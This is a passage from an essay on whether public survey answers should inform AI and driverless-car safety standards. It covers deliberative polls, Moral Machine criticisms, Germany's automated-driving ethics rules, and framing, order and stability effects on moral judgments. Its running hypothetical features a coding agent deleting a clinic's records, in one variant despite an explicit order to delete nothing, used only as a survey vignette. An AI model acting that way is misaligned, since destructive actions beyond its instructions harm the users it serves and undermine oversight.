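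Respondents can also filter their own answers. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations. Savulescu and colleagues would use these exercises, where feasible, before policymakers deliberate.

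Deliberation comes closer than an ordinary survey to Rawls's demand that judges look into the facts and hear every side. It also has an advantage over filtering by scholars, because an opinion that people revise themselves is still theirs. Scholars can detect some errors more easily. A psychologist who compares two randomised groups can find an order effect that no respondent would notice. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study in which order and framing affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. This is also discouraging for deliberative polls, which rely on reflection to improve people's answers.

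Respondents may also struggle to compare judgments with theories. The encyclopedia reports an objection that many people have no general moral principles, or have conflicting ones, and that their views don't divide along the lines philosophers use. One response is to ask the public only for judgments about cases and leave the theories to philosophers. A philosopher could still reject the public's judgments, but one who never changed a theory in response would not really be seeking an equilibrium between theories and judgments.

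In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's consumer AI act, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The act covers predictive, decision-making algorithms, not generative AI. The lab compared the participants' results with those of control groups.

A control group matters because opinion can change without deliberation. Suppose that support for mandatory testing rises from 50% to 64% among participants, and from 50% to 55% in a similar group that answers both questionnaires but doesn't deliberate. The best estimate of the effect of deliberation is the difference between the two increases, which is 9 percentage points. The size of the group also matters, because a result near 50% from a random sample has a margin of error of about 7 points with 202 people and about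 14 with 52. A group the size of Colorado's therefore gives only a rough picture of the state.

The size of a shift also doesn't show whether people's judgments improved. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined how group opinion changed after deliberation and how this related to what participants had said. Expressed support for a position strongly predicted a shift towards it, especially when participants justified their statements well. Novel arguments did not strengthen this link. The result on justification gives some support to the hope that deliberation filters out bad reasons, although people who justify their views well may also be persuasive in other ways. The result on novelty is harder to reconcile with the idea that deliberation helps mainly by raising points that people had missed.

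### Who chooses the filters

Someone has to decide which answers count as biased, which theories to consult and what to put in the briefing materials, so critics can object that these choices determine the result. The preference for saving younger people shows how this could happen. Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving took a broadly Kantian approach and strictly prohibited distinctions by age in unavoidable accidents. Savulescu and colleagues tested the same preference against their three theories and concluded that age might be relevant. In his later paper, Savulescu argues that utilitarianism and contractualism both support priority for the young, at least when they would live longer. Adding two egalitarian theories to the list could turn this majority into a minority. He agrees that a complete exercise would include more theories, but this doesn't settle which ones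 to add.

A filter that sounds neutral can still favour one side. A rule that excludes people with something at stake would remove the clinic's clients from a survey about lost records. Rechnitzer and Schmidt discuss a similar worry about people who have suffered discrimination. They think Rawls's condition could admit these people's judgments if those people would still hold them were they not personally affected. But they would prefer to drop the advance screening and weigh suspected bias when comparing judgments with theories, because a judgment excluded at the start can't be examined or corrected later. They acknowledge that screening saves time, and a regulator with thousands of survey answers and a deadline may need it.

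Deliberative polls face the same objection when their sponsors have an interest in the outcome. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced an autumn 2025 forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and promised to publish the findings. The lab said more companies would join a 2026 forum. A regulator who wanted to use the 2025 results would need to know who chose the questions and the briefing materials, although the companies' involvement doesn't show that the forum was biased.

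The best reply starts from Rawls's 1951 paper, which defined competent judges by qualities that help people find things out, such as knowledge and open-mindedness, rather than by the conclusions they reach. If competent judges were by definition people who accepted certain principles, their agreement with those principles would prove nothing. Researchers can follow the same rule by setting their screening conditions before they see any answers, and by screening for problems such as misunderstanding and order effects, whatever the respondent concluded.

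This makes the screening hard to rig but also weak, because a calm, well-informed and disinterested person can still be confident in a terrible moral belief. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who believes that morality requires an occasional random killing. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that this belief would almost certainly not survive comparison with everything else people have reason to believe. They are probably right, but then the comparison removes the belief rather than the screening, so the choice of theories matters again.

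A regulator could reduce this problem by repeating the comparison with several lists of theories, chosen by people who disagree, and publishing which judgments pass under each list. Raw survey answers have a similar problem, because someone still has to choose the questions. The Moral Machine, for example, offered no third option. The narrow judgment about users who ignore warnings would probably pass under most lists. Whether a developer owes the clinic less care might well depend on the list. If so, the regulator would have to defend its choice of theory in public.

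## The view that standards should not rest on survey answers

Some philosophers want to keep survey answers out of safety standards altogether, because a regulator that can defend its choice of moral theory in public may not need them. If a good theory implies that a developer owes the clinic full care, the regulator can give the theory's reasons, and adding that 70% of respondents agree doesn't strengthen those reasons. Most of these philosophers developed their arguments against the Moral Machine. The fiercest, John Harris, called the project "useless" and its creators "Moral Machinists". Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) answer him at length in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. They think surveys about driverless cars can inform law and ethics if researchers design them carefully.

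### The gap between what people believe and what is right

Harris compares polling people about ethics to settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer they would prefer. A survey measures what respondents believe. Even if 96% of them believe an agent may not delete records the clinic wants kept, they could be wrong. To conclude from the survey that the agent may not delete the records, a regulator needs a further premise about why the respondents' belief matters.

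LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes how AI researchers can skip this premise without noticing. They often measure progress with a benchmark, which is a dataset plus a way of scoring a system's performance on it. A high score on a dataset of correctly labelled photographs means that the system recognises objects well, but a high score on moral dilemmas labelled with the majority's answers means only that the system tends to agree with the majority. Researchers who call such a system ethical are using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. More recently, Gros, Kester and colleagues developed an "Ethical Goal Function", a quantitative model of society's moral preferences for automated vehicles. On LaCroix's view, even if a car followed such a function perfectly, whether it behaved ethically would still be an open question.

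LaCroix thinks dilemmas make particularly bad benchmarks, because philosophers design them to have no clear answer. Philosophers use them to compare cases. For example, it seems permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save five. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, explained such differences by proposing that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. LaCroix would conclude only that if your intuitions are roughly these, this principle explains them, which leaves open whether the intuitions are right.

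An anti-realist, who believes there are no objective moral facts, could reply that public opinion is then the best available target. LaCroix grants this, but objects that researchers often present their results as more than public opinion. Paulo and colleagues take the reply further, arguing that if moral relativism is true, the truth of a moral judgment depends on a person's or group's beliefs, traditions and practices, so public opinion bears directly on what is right. But this favours surveys that capture a group's settled morality. Harris argues that public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and personal experience, and a relativist can agree with him that snap answers in an online game are a poor record of it.

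A better reply avoids theories of moral truth. The arguments from consent and acceptance already supply the further premise, and neither requires the public to be right, so the gap between belief and truth is mainly a problem for the argument from evidence. Paulo and colleagues make a related point about legislation, where in principle any majority preference may become law if it is constitutional.

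### Majorities and the German rule

Majority consent to a standard is less reassuring when the majority wants to put the risk on other people. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) ruled that, in an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

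A car that followed the Moral Machine's results would break the commission's rule on personal features, because sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences the researchers found. The commission reported the year before those results appeared, so it wasn't overruling them. But its rule is the kind of protection critics have in mind, because it applies no matter how many people would vote against it.

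It isn't clear that most people would vote against the German commission's rules. Paulo and colleagues discuss experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who asked respondents how driverless cars should be programmed. With only two options, 96.1% preferred to save children over elderly people. When respondents could also choose to treat both equally, 77.3% did so, and only 22.2% still chose the children. Some may have picked equality because it was the only option that didn't mention killing, and assumed that nobody would die. In a second study that avoided this problem, 61.1% still chose equality. When the choice was between saving more lives or fewer, only 17.9% chose equality, and 81.6% wanted to save more. So a majority agreed with the commission on age, and a larger majority wanted cars to limit the number of deaths, which the commission partly allowed.

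The Moral Machine's creators dispute this reading. They let some visitors correct the preferences their choices implied by moving sliders, such as one between children and elderly people. More than 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider, but the preference for the young stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict what they had just chosen. They also point out that "equality" is ambiguous. A respondent might want the car to ignore age or to choose at random, and a random choice would hit the larger group about half the time.

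Even if better surveys still found a majority for sparing the young, that preference could conflict with the law, and Harris insists that nobody can debate life-and-death rules apart from it. He cites an English case in which prosecutors charged two shipwrecked sailors with murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to save themselves and a third man. Paulo and colleagues reply that laws change and are sometimes immoral, so a conflict with the law doesn't make a preference wrong. The case also differs from regulation because the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a regulator decides in advance about crashes that will recur.

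Paulo and colleagues concede that a majority may want to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, and that "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". Constitutional rights can justify dismissing some preferences, and ethical theories may justify dismissing others. Because the grounds for dismissal have to come from outside the survey, standards can't adopt majority preferences directly, but there is still room to use those preferences within limits drawn from other sources.

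### Crash dilemmas as a guide to engineering

Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that the Moral Machine's questions guarantee bad answers. Respondents who must choose between a doctor and a homeless person, and know nothing else about them, have only those labels to base their choice on. Including the labels also suggests that they matter.

Her deeper objection is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves away from a child makes one decision, but a rule that all cars must do so changes everyone's risks. She imagines a supermarket car park where children run around safely while cars veer into elderly people, who lose access to public places. If cars always swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians will be safer walking in the road than on the pavement. A car that spares only pedestrians who cross legally would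 in effect punish jaywalking with death.

The car park example is exaggerated, since cars there are usually slow and the rule would apply only when a car couldn't stop in time. But even a rarely used rule would put the extra risk on the same group every time, and a respondent judging one crash is unlikely to notice this. Thinking about policy also brings in options that the dilemma leaves out. Jaques suggests guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines, so that cars seldom face such a choice. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving likewise wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas, through better sensors and brakes or by restricting the cars to controllable environments. It also denied that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.

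The dilemmas also treat the outcome of each choice as certain. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that a driverless car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty in a changing environment. LaCroix describes how a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The car's software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. A strict standard for detecting pedestrians might have helped her in a way that public opinion about whom a car should sacrifice would not.

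Paulo and colleagues defend the use of unrealistic cases in pairs that differ in one detail. If that detail changes people's judgments in a stable way across large populations, the comparison may be informative even though neither case could occur. They leave open whether this defence succeeds. If it does, such comparisons help researchers find out which features people care about, but they don't help an engineer decide how reliably a car must detect a bicycle.

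Researchers can also ask better questions, about policies rather than which victim to choose. For example, respondents could judge whether every coding agent should have to ask before it deletes data. Jaques ends her paper by wondering whether a game could make questions about policies as much fun as the Moral Machine, and says she is working on it. Her criticism therefore applies to a common type of survey, not to surveys in general.

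LaCroix also worries that if researchers accept performance on trolley problems as a standard, a carmaker could call its car ethical because its choices match the average respondent's. Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, sees theories that combine people's moral votes by computer as a "great danger" for democracies. Rigley's (2022) summary of the paper, which has the same title, reports two further objections. Etienne thinks manufacturers use moral claims to push for favourable regulation, for example when they argue that driverless cars will avoid grave human errors. He also thinks the chain of responsibility breaks when a car, which is not a moral agent, makes the moral decision.

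In the deletion case, the clinic's complaint is that the developer ignored its own test results. The developer might cite a survey in which most people said they would also have let the agent carry on without asking, but a survey about the agent's choice would draw attention away from the choice the developer made.

This is a good reason not to let companies choose the questions or treat the answers as certification. But companies can still influence standards when the public has no say. The German commission's members included a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. Their presence doesn't show that the rules favoured carmakers, but a regulator worried about industry influence has to watch expert panels as well as surveys.

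### The debunking argument

Even people who accept agreement as evidence in principle may doubt this particular evidence. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed a well-known argument of this kind from experiments on framing effects. He aimed it at moral intuitionists, who think that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Adapted to a regulator, the argument is:

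1. If wording or order often changes people's judgments of a type of case, although the facts stay the same, those judgments are unreliable.
2. Wording and order often change moral judgments of the types of case that surveys use.
3. A regulator who ought to know that certain judgments are unreliable should not rely on them without independent confirmation.
4. Regulators ought to know about these effects, because psychologists have published them.
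5. Therefore, regulators should not rely on such judgments without independent confirmation.

Premise 2 is the empirical one, and experiments can support it for one type of case and refute it for another. Premises 1 and 3 are claims about what makes evidence good enough to use. Premise 4 depends on what psychologists have published and on how much a regulator ought to read.

Premise 1 is too simple. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and a change of wording raises the share who say yes from 44% to 56%. Averaged over the two wordings, half the answers are right whichever answer is correct, so the survey is no more reliable than a coin toss. Now suppose the same 12-point effect raises the share from 84% to 96%. On average, 90% of the answers are right if yes is correct, which is reliable enough for many purposes, but only 10% are right if no is correct. The regulator can't tell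 from the framing effect which answer is correct. A framing effect of a given size is therefore most damaging where opinion is split. Where nearly everyone agrees under both wordings, critics need some other reason to think the majority is mistaken.

On this view, survey answers need independent confirmation, but that doesn't mean regulators should ignore the public. Researchers could seek confirmation by trying several wordings and checking the judgments that stay the same across them against ethical theories, which is close to what Savulescu and colleagues recommend.

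The argument also applies to the experts who would replace the public, since order and framing affect professional philosophers' judgments too. Philosophers often test their theories against intuitions about cases, so a critic who excludes the public's intuitions because of these effects must either exclude the philosophers' intuitions too or show that their theories have better support.

### Expertise about risk

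One argument against letting the public set safety standards is that most survey respondents lack the technical knowledge, just as most passengers don't know how thick an aircraft's wing should be. Few people know how often coding agents delete data by mistake or how much a confirmation step would reduce the problem. The German commission would license automated driving only if it promised to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". Checking whether a car meets this test requires crash data, statistics and an understanding of how the car works.

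Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but that doesn't make them experts on whether the risk is tolerable. Suppose engineers estimate that a coding agent performs 10 million storage tasks a year and wrongly destroys a customer's data in 50 of them. A confirmation step would cut this to 5, but it would interrupt users 200,000 times a year for 30 seconds each, or about 1,670 hours in total. Preventing each of the 45 losses would take about 37 hours of users' time. The engineers are the right people to estimate these numbers, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether saving one customer's data is worth 37 hours of other people's time.

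The commission's test also requires a moral judgment. Suppose driverless cars reduce deaths in a city from 100 a year to 60, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The total falls, but pedestrians bear more of the risk and may gain little in return. Crash statistics cannot show whether that is acceptable. The commission's rules partly address this by saying that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, but that is a moral principle rather than a technical finding.

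The reply works only if respondents know the numbers. Someone who doesn't know the drawbacks of a confirmation step may well demand that agents never delete anything by mistake, which wouldn't help a regulator. Engineers would have to supply the estimates, and researchers would have to put them in the vignette and check that respondents understood them. This is harder than running an ordinary opinion poll, but respondents wouldn't have to become engineers. According to Paulo and colleagues, Jean-François Bonnefon described a similar division of labour when commenting on the German commission. He saw nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but regretted that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

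### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is factual. If judgments about AI harms barely change with wording, hold across many countries and predict what people do when something is at stake, the debunking argument will lose its empirical premise and Savulescu and colleagues' filters will have less to remove. If the judgments shift easily, agreement will be poor evidence about what is right, though someone who argues from consent could still want to count the judgments. The argument from expertise depends heavily on how far people's views of a risk change once they learn the numbers.

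Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. Suppose that a well-informed majority would rather accept 50 lost databases a year than confirm deletions, that its answer stays the same across wordings and over time, and that the leading ethical theories favour the confirmation step. A strict critic would require the step, because on this view the majority's preference is no reason against it. Someone who thinks that shared judgments should help set standards would count the preference against the step, though an argument from consent is weak if most of the losses fall on businesses that never agreed to the risk. Savulescu and colleagues would ask whether any ethical theory supports the majority. If none did, they would exclude its preference, as they excluded the preference for saving women before men. Otherwise, they would have to decide how much weight to give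 the theories that support it.

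## Do the answers survive changes of wording, order and time?

Survey answers are more useful to a regulator if they stay the same when nothing morally important changes. The debunking argument depends on the premise that they often don't. Researchers have tested this by rewording cases, reordering them and asking the same people again on other days. Most of this work uses dilemmas about epidemics, runaway trains and scarce organs, so applying its results to AI means extrapolating. Experiments on driverless cars are an exception, and they provide evidence about the effects of wording.

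### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group reads about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and is told that 400 people will die under the first. In the original experiment, 72% chose the first programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths.

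McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral options once by their good outcomes and once by their bad ones. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When each respondent saw only one version, the average d was 0.50. If people's leanings follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided, this means about 40% would choose an option under one wording and 60% under the other.

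This average is probably too high, because studies that find nothing are harder to publish. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and that many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They used a standard procedure to estimate the results of missing small studies, added 93 of these estimates, and recalculated the average as 0.22, which is about the difference between 46% and 54%. The correction is a guess about studies nobody has seen, but the effect was still clearly above zero. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid, whereas many findings on priming, in which subtle cues supposedly influence judgments, have failed to replicate.

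Under the same bell-curve assumption, an effect of 0.22 would only lower agreement with a judgment from 95% to about 92%, but it could turn a narrow majority into a minority.

The average is a poor guide to how wording would affect a particular AI vignette. When the researchers compared types of scenario, 207 of the 243 results came from the disease problem or a close variation on it. Scenarios with no lives at stake produced a similar effect, 0.43 compared with 0.51, but there were only 25 such results. The effects also varied so much that, before the correction for publication bias, the effect in a new case could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to more than 1. Researchers will have to run an experiment to find out whether people judge a confirmation step differently when it "saves 45 databases out of 50" than when it "leaves 5 databases out of 50 to be destroyed".

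Training in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first version they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other group were 83% and 43%.

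Some psychologists doubt that the two versions state the same facts. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it may be rational to choose the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then affect people equally whenever they see it. In their experiment, respondents who had already answered one problem were less affected by the wording of the next, because their second answers moved towards those the opposite wording produced. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, but the wording affected them no less.

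Single words can also affect answers, at least when they carry a strong moral charge. In *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019), 567 people decided whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents. Only 5.0% gave the money away when the choice was whether to "boost" the stranger, compared with 29.5% when it was whether to "steal" from the stranger. Most of the milder words, such as "give", "take" and "demand", produced results too similar to tell apart. The experiment measured what people did with real money rather than their moral judgments, though a separate sample's moral ratings of the words predicted the differences well. "Steal" also suggests that the money already belongs to the stranger, so it arguably adds a fact. A vignette in which an agent "destroys the clinic's property" could have the same problem, while choosing between "deletes" and "erases" is unlikely to make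 much difference.

### A third option for the driverless car

The Moral Machine had no equal-treatment option, and the dispute over that omission concerns both how the answers are worded and which answers are offered. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about programming driverless cars, randomly assigning them to answer with or without that option. Of those without it, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment.

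The extra option changes the question, so this isn't strictly a framing effect. People who would prefer not to choose by sex, but would rather save women if they had to choose, can give both answers without contradicting themselves.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same journal that the new option had a framing problem of its own. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they point out that it is the only option that doesn't mention killing, and suggest that it could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with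 that wording on half of the questions.

Wording may not explain all of that drop. The first study recruited samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, while the second used a convenience sample of Americans from another online platform. Randomly assigning the two wordings within one sample would have isolated the effect of wording. Despite the drop, 92.6% of participants in the second study wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The exception was obedience to the law, where equal treatment had been the most popular answer in the first study, but 53.1% in the second preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

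A third method uses data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who could adjust sliders to show their preferences. The middle position meant equal treatment, so no answer had to be worded in a way that made it sound appealing. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number of lives or crossing legally. The visitors' earlier choices had implied a preference for saving people of high status, but this largely disappeared when they could state their view directly.

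Slider users and people who answered the reworded questions both wanted cars to save more lives rather than fewer and to ignore gender, fitness and status. They differed on age, with most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanting equal treatment and the slider users mostly favouring the young. The dispute is a reason to rely on a judgment only after several methods with different weaknesses have produced it. The sliders and the original Moral Machine choices are not fully separate methods, because the same visitors completed both in the same session.

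### The case that comes second

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups. All three groups judged pairs of moral cases differently depending on which case came first, and the effect was about the same size in each. This result challenged the expertise defence, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes as the argument that experiments on lay people do not show that trained philosophers' judgments are equally unreliable.

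The 2015 experiment gave the philosophers a better chance to resist such effects. Every respondent judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, in which someone uses a lever to open a trapdoor under the victim. Respondents rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

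| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | −0.5 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |

Half of the respondents also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to give both cases the same rating, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them.

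Order effects are often lopsided. Here, Switch moved by a full point and Push by less than a third of a point. A likely explanation is that people want to judge similar cases alike but hold some judgments more firmly than others, so they adjust the weaker judgment when it comes second. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker can easily become stricter about the switch, on which they had no strong view. Someone who has just accepted the switch still finds it awful to push a person to his death, and would rather judge the two cases differently than approve of it.

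A more charitable interpretation is that respondents learn from Push. It makes vivid that a bystander dies to save the others, and a person who notices this may be right to judge Switch more critically. This could explain some of the effect in people new to the cases, but it is a weaker explanation for philosophers who had known both cases for years.

If judgments about AI harms follow the same pattern, question order will mostly change answers about the harder case. For example, a survey might ask about two agents, one that deletes records despite an explicit order to delete nothing and one that deletes them after a vague order to clear out old storage. Respondents who read about the explicit order first will probably judge the second agent more harshly than those who read about the vague order first. Question order should have little effect on judgments of the first agent. A regulator could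 therefore rely most on the answers about the first agent, although it would hardly need a survey to judge that case.

Order might also influence the principles that people use to check their judgments. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The doctrine says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Such an order effect would be a problem for critical filtering, because philosophers could be adjusting their theories to fit the judgments the survey had just produced. The effect did not reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, but the design had changed in several ways, so it is still unclear whether order affects endorsement of the doctrine.

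Changing the order of questions doesn't always change the answers. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked about 25 everyday cases of jumping a queue, such as a customer at a deli who has dropped his spoon and wants a new one without waiting. Half of the respondents estimated how each case would affect the people involved before saying whether it was acceptable to jump the queue. The other half answered in the reverse order. The researchers found no order effect in any of the cases. They suggest that people had already weighed the consequences before judging, so it didn't matter when the survey asked about them.

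This is mildly reassuring for a survey that asks about both the size of a loss and the blame for it. But the study changed the order of two blocks of questions, so it doesn't contradict the experiments that changed the order of cases. It was also small, with 301 respondents split among a deli, a bathroom and an airport, or about 50 people for each order in each place. At that size, and with opinion evenly divided, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 28 percentage points. The 25 results together are more informative. If order had shifted every case by 15 points, about eight of the tests should have been significant. So the study makes a general effect of that size unlikely, though a large effect in one or two cases could have gone undetected.

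### How many judgments survive

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed earlier experiments in 2016 and concluded that about 80% of moral judgments subject to framing effects do not change with the frame. If so, a regulator might tolerate changes in the remaining 20%, especially where a large majority gives the same answer.

McDonald and colleagues object to how she reached the figure. Most of the experiments showed each frame to a different group, and she took the difference between the groups as the share of people whose judgment the frame had changed. But as in the deletion study, that difference is only the minimum share. A 20-point difference means that the frame changed at least 20% of judgments, so at most 80% survive.

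The true figure might still be close to 80%. For it to be much lower, many people would have to respond to a frame in the opposite way from everyone else, and it isn't obvious why they would. Showing both frames to the same person seems to be the direct test, but respondents tend to stick close to their first answer, which can make their judgments look firmer than they are. Only 19 of the articles in the meta-analysis used this design.

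An average of 80% would also hide differences between judgments. For example, nearly everyone might keep their view that an agent must not ignore an explicit ban, while half might change their minds about a vague instruction. McDonald and colleagues add that the amount of unreliability people should accept depends on what is at stake, which an experiment can't settle.

### Ten sessions on the same kidneys

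Test-retest stability is how often a person gives the same answer to the same case on another occasion. Boerstler and colleagues measured something similar by asking people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. The judgments concern patients, but the researchers were interested in AI because systems are trained on such answers. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as how many years a transplant would add to their lives and how many dependants they had. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features so that respondents would be less likely to recognise them.

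The first study recruited 30 people and the second recruited 82, but the analysis covers only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had a clear favourite, whom respondents chose more than 99% of the time. Stability on these pairs was also at least 99%. On the three pairs that divided people, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

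The 99% is less informative than it looks, because if almost every answer in every session favours the same patient, hardly anyone can have been changing their mind. The divided pairs are more informative, because an even split could come from two groups that each gave the same answer every time or from people who chose at random each time. The results fall between these extremes, closer to two consistent groups.

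Boerstler and colleagues' stability figure of about 86% is the share of a person's answers that match that person's more frequent choice. This share can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. A person with a stability of 86% who answers independently each time would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Some people never changed their answers and others were close to coin-tossing, so the average match rate across people would be somewhat higher than 76%.

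Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changes. On the divided pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be. Some people may have been indifferent between the patients. Changing their answers would then be consistent with their views, although the patients would have reason to object to this way of choosing.

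A second analysis compared statistical models of how people chose. Models fitted to two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the researchers fitted each single-session model to far less data than the models that compared different people. Artificial respondents that followed a fixed rule scored only 88.6% when their sessions were modelled separately. The gap between that score and real people's 79.6% is better evidence than the comparison between people that ways of choosing vary from day to day.

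Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of people reversed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. This makes it less likely that only questions about kidneys produce unstable answers. Neither study asked about harm caused by AI. If stability depends mainly on how close a decision feels, answers about clear-cut AI harms should be stable even though the technology is new, and answers about close cases should be less stable.

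### What noise does to a total

When a survey asks thousands of people, it's natural to hope that their random changes will cancel out. They do so completely only if opinion is evenly divided. Suppose that a share p of people would say yes on their considered view, and that each answer, yes or no, has a probability f of flipping at random. The survey will then find

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − 2f).

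If p is 60% and f is 14%, this is 0.516 + 0.056, or about 57%. More people start with yes than with no, so more flip from yes to no than the other way. A larger sample will make the estimate of 57% more precise but won't move it closer to 60%.

Flips of this kind pull every result towards 50%, so they can't reverse a majority but can make it look smaller. With the same 14% noise, a true 80% would appear as about 72% and fail a test that required 75% agreement. Noise also shrinks differences between versions. In the deletion study, blame rose from 60% to 72% when the developer had ignored test results. If these were the true figures, a survey with the same noise would find a rise from about 57% to 66%. It would need about 490 readers per version, instead of 240, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

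In real surveys, noise may not affect both answers equally. Suppose 60% of people lean towards yes, but they are less sure of themselves and give the opposite answer 20% of the time, while the others do so 5% of the time. The survey will then show an even split. Researchers can't detect this from a single session. They have to ask the question again, or at least ask how confident people are.

### Remedies and their limits

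Counterbalancing, which means showing each order to an equal number of respondents, lets researchers measure an order effect but doesn't remove it. Switch had an average rating of 3.7 over both orders, but it averaged 3.2 among people who saw it first and 4.2 among people who saw it second. Ratings of Push changed much less, so the two changes don't offset each other. Researchers can avoid the influence of earlier cases by using only each person's first answer, but they would then discard much of their data and lose the judgments people make when they compare cases.

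Testing each claim with many vignettes makes the result depend less on the details of any one story. Suppose that the effect of ignored test results varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A study with one story could easily misestimate the general effect by 8 points, however many people read it. With 16 stories drawn at random from the same range, the typical error from the choice of stories falls to 2 points. Adding stories doesn't correct a flaw they all share. The Moral Machine, for example, generated a vast number of different crashes, but people could not ask the car to ignore age in any of them.

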